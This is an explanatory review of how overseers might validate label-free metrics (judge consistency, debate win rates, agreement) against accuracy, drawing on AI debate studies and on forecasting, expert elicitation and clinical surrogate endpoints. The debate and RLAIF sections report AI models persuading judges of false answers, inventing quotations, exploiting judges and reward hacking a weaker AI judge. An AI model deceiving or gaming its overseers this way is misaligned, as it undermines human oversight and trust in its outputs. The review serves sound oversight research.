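Using consistency to choose between judges is riskier than using it to decide which of a model's answers to trust. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compared two small judges with nine people who scored the same 300 responses. The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs. The more stable judge, LLaMA-3-8B, correlated less with the people's average score (0.275) than Qwen2.5-7B did (0.340). It also scored the responses 23 points too high on average on a 100-point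 scale, compared with 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B. An overseer could not detect that error by checking whether LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score three times.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a similar pattern among ten models from several companies. They measured whether a model applies a concept the same way when it produces something and when it later checks it. For example, a model might have to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, and then answer its own question. If it doesn't choose "none of the above", it has been inconsistent, which we can detect without an answer key.

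Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions. In the fitted relationship, a consistency score 0.3 higher (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) goes with about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

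The pattern holds across models but not within a single model. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, its consistency on a medical topic did not predict how many mistakes it repeated on that topic. The result can therefore help someone choose a model, but not decide which of its answers to doubt.

The result is also fragile. It rests on only ten models, and the association is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036) when the analysis accounts for that small number. The association weakened considerably when one test, which measures whether a model accepts a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, was left out. Mancoridis and Hitzig also warn that their measure may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it reads would look consistent on many of the tests but judge poorly.

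## Win rate and persuasiveness in AI debates

Researchers have tested win rate, which scores debaters rather than judges, more directly than any other label-free metric on debates with known answers. Khan and colleagues asked whether judges are right more often when debaters are more persuasive. If so, an overseer without an answer key could improve debaters by making them win more.

### One rating for each debater

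A win rate depends on the opponent, so it can't directly compare debaters who faced different ones. Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each debater has a rating E, and its expected win rate against another debater, averaged over both ways of assigning the answers, is

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's E − own E)/400))

Under Elo, a debater's expected win rate is 50% against an opponent with an equal rating and 76% with a 200-point lead. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimized the squared error between expected and observed win rates, which requires no answer key. Ratings from TrueSkill, an alternative to Elo, had a correlation of about 0.99 with these, so the choice of rating system hardly mattered.

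With the key, they could also give each debater two ratings, one for when it defends the true answer and one for when it defends the false answer. If two copies of a debater argue against each other, one of them always has the true answer. The same formula then gives the judge's accuracy:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating when false − rating when true)/400))

Accuracy therefore depends on the gap between the two ratings. If a debater is equally persuasive on both sides, the judge is right 50% of the time, however persuasive the debater is. A gap of 200 points in favor of the correct answer raises accuracy to 76%. The formula doesn't imply that the gap grows as a debater gets more persuasive overall, so Khan and colleagues tested this experimentally.

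### Twenty debaters and two sets of questions

The 20 debaters came from four models, each given varying amounts of help with its speeches. In best-of-N, the debater writes as many as 32 versions of a speech, and another model picks the one most likely to persuade a judge. In critique-and-refinement, the debater rewrites its speech after reading criticism. Neither method uses the answer key.

The debaters then played a tournament on 291 questions about the hidden stories. Running all 190 possible pairings would have been expensive, so each of the four rounds paired debaters with similar records, for 40 matches in total. The debaters argued both sides of every question, and GPT-4 Turbo judged each transcript twice, once with the debaters in each order. To measure accuracy, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

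Debaters won more often when they defended the true answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Accuracy on the new questions correlated strongly with the ratings from the old ones. This is good evidence for the metric, because the ratings came from different questions and used no labels.

The 20 debaters were based on only four models, with seven using GPT-4 Turbo, seven Claude 2.1, five GPT-3.5 Turbo and one Claude 1.3. The underlying model was the strongest indicator of persuasiveness, and the five GPT-3.5 debaters took the last five places. Part of the correlation between win rate and accuracy may arise because more capable models are better both at persuading and at finding evidence. But accuracy also rose with win rate among best-of-N versions of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 alone, so the choice of speeches probably contributed too.

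A rating also depends on the judge. In one match, a Claude 2.1 debater beat a GPT-3.5 debater 86.5% of the time according to GPT-4 Turbo, and 70.5% of the time according to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which read the same transcripts. Taken alone, these results imply rating gaps of about 320 and 150 points. Accuracy rose with debater rating for all three judges that Khan and colleagues tried, but the relationship was weaker when different models picked the speeches and judged the debates.

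Debaters' ratings from AI judges only roughly predicted how accurate human judges would be. GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 across the AI judges, and people judged its debates more accurately than those of two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60. But the results with human judges were very similar for the two weaker debaters, despite the 139-point gap in their ratings. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and AI models differ in what persuades them.

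An argument can persuade for reasons unrelated to its merits. AI judges favoured longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues couldn't tell at first whether a better prompt had improved the arguments or only lengthened them. They then limited each speech to between 70 and 150 words.

Accuracy can mislead developers too. Some models conceded when they had to defend a false answer, which made the judge's task easy and raised the judge's accuracy. Conceding lowers a debater's win rate, so Khan and colleagues recommend using ratings, not accuracy, to choose between versions of a debater.

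### Selecting human judges by agreement

Khan and colleagues selected their human judges from 30 candidates. The candidates first practised on 24 easier questions, seeing the correct answer after each verdict, and then judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group's consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low in quality.

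After choosing the 21 judges, the researchers checked the candidates' accuracy and found that it ranked them much as agreement with the consensus did. This is a small, direct test of agreement as a way to rank judges of debates and consultancies, and agreement worked on questions that most candidates could probably answer. If the consensus is right on every question, a judge's agreement with it equals the judge's accuracy, but on questions where the consensus is wrong, the judges who agree with it most do worst.

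The selected judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates without interaction, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Combining up to six people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge read a newly generated debate, so a poor debate on a question affected only one vote. Khan and colleagues did not determine how much of the gain came from varying the judges and how much from varying the debates. For the GPT-4 Turbo judge, taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and further verdicts added nothing.

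### Why the relationship reverses in consultancy

In consultancy, the win rate is how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer. Let t be the share of true answers that the judge accepts and f the share of false ones. If the consultant argues for each equally often,

win rate = (t + f) / 2

accuracy = ½ + (t − f) / 2

Once a consultant wins more than half the time, the judge's maximum accuracy falls as the win rate rises. It equals 1.5 minus the win rate, so a consultant who wins 80% of the time leaves the judge at most 70% accurate, and one who always wins leaves the judge at 50%.

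This arithmetic explains part of the fall in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found, because they added a point to their fit with a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. But they also found that when best-of-N made consultants more persuasive, those arguing for the false answer gained more than those arguing for the true one. With best-of-16 consultants, the GPT-4 Turbo judge was right 54% of the time, compared with 76% after debates.

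Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so selection could improve the defense of false answers more. In longer consultancies, as the judge asked more questions, consultants on both sides became less persuasive and the judge became more accurate.

In debate, one debater's win is the other's loss, so two copies of the same debater each win half the time, whether the judge is always right or always wrong. A debater's rating comes from matches against other debaters, so it can rise without forcing the judge's accuracy down.

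Debate also gives one debater a reason to present evidence the judge might otherwise miss. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the false answer. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the debater arguing for the true answer had chosen poor quotations. A better debater can fix this by choosing better quotations, while a more persuasive consultant makes it harder for the judge to get the key evidence.

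The relationship changes again if the consultant chooses its own answer, as a chatbot does. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were equally convinced by such a consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. If the consultant is right on a share h of questions and the judge accepts its answer on a share q, regardless of whether it is right, then

accuracy = q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − h)

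If a consultant is right 80% of the time, raising the rate at which the judge accepts the consultant's answer (q) from 60% to 90% raises the judge's accuracy from 56% to 74%. If the consultant is right 30% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 46% to 34%. An overseer can measure q without an answer key, but not how often the consultant is right (h).

Kenton and colleagues also tested a debate in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges followed the first debater's choice less often than the consultant's. They were slightly less accurate than in consultancy when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

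An overseer therefore can't assume that a relationship between win rate and accuracy fitted on debates will hold for consultancies, where even its direction may be different. The overseer also can't assume that a relationship fitted with assigned sides will hold when the AI system chooses its side.

### Quotations that the judge can trust

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could support their claims with quotations. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked it for the judge as verified if it matched exactly and unverified if it didn't. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and GPT-4 Turbo invented fewer quotations than the weaker models did. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

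Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with only arguments, only quotations, or both. In both protocols, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because the side arguing for the false answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the freedom to interpret the evidence helped that side.

The program that marked quotations as verified or unverified helped only if the judge paid attention to the marks. With a simple prompt, the AI judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompt and tested it by changing the marks in finished transcripts. With the new prompt, accuracy fell when they marked the true side's quotations as unverified and was high when they marked the false side's as unverified.

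The relationship between win rate and accuracy depends on a check that neither debater can fake. Khan and colleagues point out that without one, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the false answer is true, and the judge could not tell.

Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Khan and colleagues found that on nine of ten public test sets, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Claude 2 did no better at judging GPT-4's debates than at answering the questions itself. If the judge relies on its own knowledge, the debaters' persuasiveness has little effect on accuracy.

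Kenton and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings for debaters, but hid an article from the judge in only three of their nine tasks. Stronger debaters were associated with higher judge accuracy on a range of tasks, even when the judge was a weaker model, though the effect was smaller than in earlier studies. Best-of-N selection made little difference, whereas it had clearly raised accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates.

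Elasky and colleagues examined how much a judge gains from hearing an opponent when no information is hidden from the judge. In their format, one model proposes an answer and a critic says whether it agrees. Debate beat consultancy in only three of the five model pairings, those where the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw just the answer. In those three, the judge's score after the debate was within 3 percentage points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge who saw just the answer.

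Persuasiveness is hard to interpret. If a judge always follows the critic, the critic's influence is at its highest and the judge is exactly as accurate as the critic. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the critic is compared with the judge alone, which an overseer can't measure without an answer key. Extra rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, the verdict after the critic's opening statement matched the final verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

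### After training on the win rate

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive speeches but did not train the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the same kind of reading questions. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. Although this training did not reward the debaters for the judge's accuracy, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this step (p < 10⁻⁶).

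When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way, the judge's accuracy did not change. This means t and f must have risen by about the same amount. Khan and colleagues saw accuracy fall, so the relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy depends on how the consultants became persuasive as well as on the protocol.

Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, neither of whom could see what the other wrote. The judge's accuracy was around 77%, close to its accuracy with debate. Either the debaters did not really refute each other or the judge did not benefit when they did. Much of the advantage of debate in this setting may come from the judge seeing evidence for both answers.

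Stronger training is a harder test of the metric. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging AI judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Here the reward was the share of eight verdicts that accepted the solution, so training directly maximised a win rate. They kept the answer key out of training and used it only to measure the results.

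Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. An overseer who saw only the win rate would have thought the model was still improving and would not have known when to stop.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's. The solver's reward rose less than without a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy did not fall after its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key.

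This result favours debate as a training method, but it doesn't make the solver's win rate against the current critic a good measure of accuracy, because that rate stays flat if both players improve at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved against a fixed solver until about 25% of the way through training. The solver improved against a fixed critic until about 40%, which is also roughly when accuracy levelled off. Win rates against fixed opponents may therefore show when learning has stopped, though this evidence comes from a single training set-up.

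When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. They suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. But when they rewarded the critic in a separate test for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it learned only slowly. The critic could learn to classify solutions accurately, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge.

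Kenton and colleagues also found that debaters can learn to exploit the judge, and they report that Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting the length of critiques, so any fitted relationship is conditional on that limit. A critic with at most 150 words may also be unable to explain a subtle error.

More optimisation doesn't always improve accuracy, even when nothing goes wrong. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gould and colleagues, who used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for debate training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but using selection to make the critic more persuasive improved it little further.

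A win rate fitted before training can therefore become misleading during training, and the single-player runs show that this can happen without visible warning. An overseer could check for this by measuring accuracy on checkable questions at several stages of training, with the same judge and length limits. No published study appears to have repeated Khan and colleagues' test this way on debaters at many stages of reinforcement learning, with ratings from one set of questions and accuracy from another.

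## How forecasting, expert elicitation and medicine use checked proxies

Forecasters, risk analysts and medical researchers also have to act before they know the right answer. A forecaster may wait decades to learn whether a prediction was right, and a trial may have to follow thousands of patients for years to show whether a drug prevents deaths. All three groups use proxies, which they can measure now in place of the outcome they care about. They check a proxy against known outcomes, then rely on it when the outcome is unknown.

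### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to test AI systems whose answers people can't grade. The tester asks the system related questions whose true answers must obey a known rule. If the system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested consistency checks on chess, where engines already play far better than people. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the engine examine eight times as many positions before each rating cut these failures by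 a factor of 3 to 6.6. Consistency therefore rose with playing strength within one engine, but they note that this doesn't necessarily hold between engines of different designs.

The forecasting test used 380 questions about future events, most of them from an existing set, and applied four checks to two OpenAI models. Each violation gets a score from 0 to 1. For negation, the score is the gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities the model gives to an event and its negation. The last two columns give the share of violations that score above 0.2.

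| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Running totals, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

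Fluri and colleagues then tried to make the models more consistent by telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its violations of Bayes' rule didn't improve. Better consistency on one check therefore didn't mean better consistency on the others.

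A forecaster who answers 50% to everything never fails the negation or paraphrase check. To find out whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, researchers need questions whose outcomes are known.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran that test with ten checks. Their main measure treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices and asks how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against them. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

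violation = −2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The violation is zero when p and q sum to 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off by 0.1, it is about 0.057, because the same gap matters more when an event is nearly certain. Their second measure is how many standard deviations the forecasts are from those of a consistent forecaster who estimates probabilities from random samples.

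The measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Paleka and colleagues tested versions of eight AI models on 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25.

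A positive correlation in this table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The figures use the betting measure.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or": P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

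With the second measure, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66, so the combined score predicted accuracy fairly well on both sets. But the negation check would have misled anyone who validated it on the website questions and then used it to rank the same forecasters on news. The conditional check was much more reliable, although Paleka and colleagues singled it out after seeing the correlations for all ten checks.

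Some of the correlation comes from general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on college-level exam questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with Brier scores, but with so few models the difference could be chance.

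Paleka and colleagues also tried to use consistency to improve forecasts. Their system asked GPT-4o mini a set of related questions and adjusted its probabilities until no bet against them was sure to win. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found the same with a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1 with access to web search. They compared six ways of revising its forecasts on 1,587 questions. Three of them matter most here:

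- Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and improved the Brier score by only 2.8%.
- Having a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.
- Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same event removed only about half of the violations and improved the Brier score by 6.6%.

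Across all six methods, the rank correlation between the reduction in violations and the gain in accuracy was about 0.06. The paper's own method was the most accurate. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the violations, using a model that was trained on resolved questions and also took the forecaster's reasoning as input. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. The reasoning may help because it can contain evidence about which of two contradictory forecasts to change, which can't be determined from the contradiction alone.

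Consistency may also be becoming less useful for ranking forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two consistency measures, which check, for example, whether a model gives Bitcoin at least as high a chance of passing $200,000 as of passing $220,000. If nearly every model passes, the check doesn't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. But Yuan and colleagues found many contradictions when they asked GPT-5.1 related questions separately, so the result depends on the test.

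*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the forecast date can leak into a test on resolved questions, so that the model recalls the outcome instead of predicting it. For a longer-range test, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Until then, nobody can say whether the correlations they found over a few months in 2024 also hold for forecasts made years ahead.

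### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

We can never learn the answers to some forecasting questions, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a policy that the government didn't adopt. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward careful forecasts on such questions. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser doesn't need the answer to calculate the payments.

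The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because once all three agree, nobody gains by changing theirs. But if they know that one of them always does the serious modelling, and they expect it to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

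The 500 million figure could still be wrong. The method's formal model assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased and independent of the others', which was badly wrong for panels of AI judges. Forecasters also have a reason to leave out information only they have, since the other group won't have considered it.

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within weeks, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India on June 30, 2021. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, one for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments), and one by lottery. The accuracy measure is a standardised error, so lower is better:

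| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 |
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both worked better than a lottery. On a second measure, which also scored forecasters' uncertainty ranges, rewarding people for matching the panel did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61). The experiment tested the reward, not whether agreement between groups indicates accuracy. The panel was much more accurate than the people trying to match it, which the organiser could confirm only because the questions resolved.

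In August 2020, they used the method on questions that would never resolve. Two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many deaths each of 13 policies would prevent, including mask mandates, school closures and a vaccine prize. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both teams drew on published epidemiological models and news stories, so they may have shared any errors in those sources.

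The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, which people could check later. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000. The actual number was just under 379,000, which was within their range of uncertainty, near the 75th percentile. They predicted about 110,000 deaths for all of 2021, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Experienced forecasters can therefore agree closely about the effects of policies while misjudging the course of the pandemic, though an error in the baseline doesn't prove that the policy estimates were wrong too.

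Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later studies of similar policies. Forecasters expected little effect from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of European regions also found little. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues note that the real orders were often looser than the one in their question, so the comparison can't show whether the forecasters were wrong.

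Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, note growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, which gives some support to choosing forecasters by their record. But a good record on short-term questions may not help on long-term ones. The organisers of a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity used reciprocal scoring for the long-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%.

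By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risk. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either side. They also don't prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody knows which long-term forecasts are right.

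Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did worse on AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, which makes the 38 questions a weak test of skill.

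Forecasters may not be good at predicting each other's forecasts, either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated others' forecasts of the long-term risk. Four months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

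Risk analysts often combine estimates from experts who disagree, for example about how likely a dam is to fail. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers that the analyst knows and the experts don't. An overseer could weight AI judges by their accuracy on checkable questions in the same way.

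For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the shares that the analyst finds over N seed questions. The analyst calculates

D = 2N × sum of sᵢ × log(sᵢ / pᵢ)

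The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions and the four ranges contain 4, 6, 6 and 4 of the true values. Eight values fall outside the expert's 90% range, when only two should. D is about 12.4 and the calibration score is 0.006. With 10 questions and the same proportions, the score is 0.10, so a small set of seed questions may not expose an overconfident expert.

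An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also uses an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. The weight is

weight = calibration score × information score

if the calibration score is above a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions. Using the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result favours the method, so researchers have argued about how well it works on questions that it hasn't used.

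Robert Clemen raised this criticism in 2008 in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*. He left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the answer to the one left out. Performance weights did not consistently beat equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the test then scores them on that same question.

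Abigail Colson and Cooke answered with a larger test, using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). When they scored performance weights on the same seed questions used to set them, the weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, judged by the product of calibration and information. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones but less well calibrated.

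This is better evidence than researchers have for any label-free metric in debates, because it covers many studies and different panels of experts. But the studies only test whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. Analysts apply the weights to the questions they care about, which usually have no known answers. A volcanologist who gives well-calibrated estimates for past eruptions may be overconfident about a volcano behaving in a new way.

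### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

The outcome that matters in a medical trial, called the true endpoint, is often survival. To get results sooner, researchers may measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or the growth of a tumour. The statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a valid surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true endpoint, and the two must be related. The surrogate must also account for the whole effect of the treatment. If T is the true endpoint, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, then

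distribution of T given S and Z = distribution of T given S

Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who took the drug must do as well as those who didn't. A trial can show that this condition fails but can't easily prove that it holds, since it may miss a small remaining effect. Checking the condition also requires data on the true endpoint, which the surrogate was supposed to replace.

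Researchers therefore also compare many trials. They estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in each trial, then fit a line through the results. If the line fits well, they can predict a new drug's effect on survival from its effect on the surrogate. Daniel Sargent and colleagues did this in 2005 for chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, with data on 20,898 patients from 18 trials. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The correlation between a treatment's effects on disease-free survival and on overall survival was about 0.92. This strongly supports using the surrogate in further trials of similar chemotherapy, but it is much weaker evidence for using it with a drug that works differently.

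People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these heartbeats in the hope of preventing deaths. Nobody had checked whether suppressing them prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by first giving patients the drugs, then randomly assigning those whose extra heartbeats were suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

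For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 treated patients died (8.3%) over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate in patients whose surrogate had improved. Extra heartbeats did indicate a higher risk of death, but the drugs also affected survival in another way, probably by causing fatal heart rhythm disturbances. Prentice's last criterion therefore failed, even though the surrogate was related to the true endpoint.

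The researchers stopped testing those two drugs in 1989 and continued with a third, moricizine, because the results for the first two didn't settle whether it was harmful. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who didn't take it. The researchers then stopped that part of the trial.

Some changes to a debate protocol could act like these drugs. In Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges, for example, forcing a consensus raised agreement but lowered accuracy. Someone who had found that agreement goes with accuracy among independent judges would have expected accuracy to rise. In forecasting, expert elicitation and medicine, a check covers only the people, questions or treatments studied, so researchers have to repeat it when any of these change. An overseer would have to repeat it after switching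 to a new judge model, moving the debates to a new subject or training the debaters further.

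## What must hold for the relationship to carry over

An overseer can't test the relationship between a label-free metric and accuracy on questions whose answers can't be checked. The relationship will carry over to those questions only if several things are the same as on the checkable ones, and Bayes' rule shows which things matter. The examples below use agreement, but the arithmetic works for any metric that sorts verdicts into high and low.

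### What high agreement is worth

Let a be the base accuracy, meaning the share of all verdicts that are right. Let h be the share of right verdicts that attract high agreement, and w the share of wrong verdicts that do. Then

chance that a high-agreement verdict is right = a × h / (a × h + (1 − a) × w)

Suppose 90% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones have high agreement. If the base accuracy is 85%, then out of 1,000 verdicts, 765 of the 850 right ones and 45 of the 150 wrong ones have high agreement. A high-agreement verdict is therefore right 765 times in 810, or 94% of the time. That falls to 75% if the base accuracy is 50%, and to 50% if the base accuracy is 25%.

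Another way to write the rule is

odds that a high-agreement verdict is right = (a / (1 − a)) × (h / w)

The ratio h/w, here 3, measures how strongly high agreement indicates that a verdict is right. If wrong verdicts get high agreement as often as right ones, the ratio is 1 and agreement adds no evidence. With a base accuracy of 85%, a high-agreement verdict is then right 85% of the time, like any other verdict.

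Doctors use the same rule to interpret tests, and they have found that both the ratio and the base rate change between groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds that the test correctly classifies 97% of each group. Another study tests the general population and finds that the test detects 72% of infections and correctly clears 92% of healthy people. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's.

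The hospital study probably makes the test look more accurate than it is, because its patients were either clearly infected or clearly not. In a real exercise test for heart disease, the ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. A set of debate questions with one obviously better answer could likewise make agreement look like a better metric than it is.

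### Five conditions

For a relationship fitted on checkable questions to hold on uncheckable ones, an overseer needs all of these:

1. The questions have correct answers.
2. The overseer knows the base accuracy, or at least a lower limit for it.
3. Judges share errors no more than they did before.
4. The judges have comparable evidence.
5. Nobody has optimised the systems for the metric since the fit.

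The protocol also has to stay the same, since higher win rates went with higher accuracy in debate and lower accuracy in consultancy.

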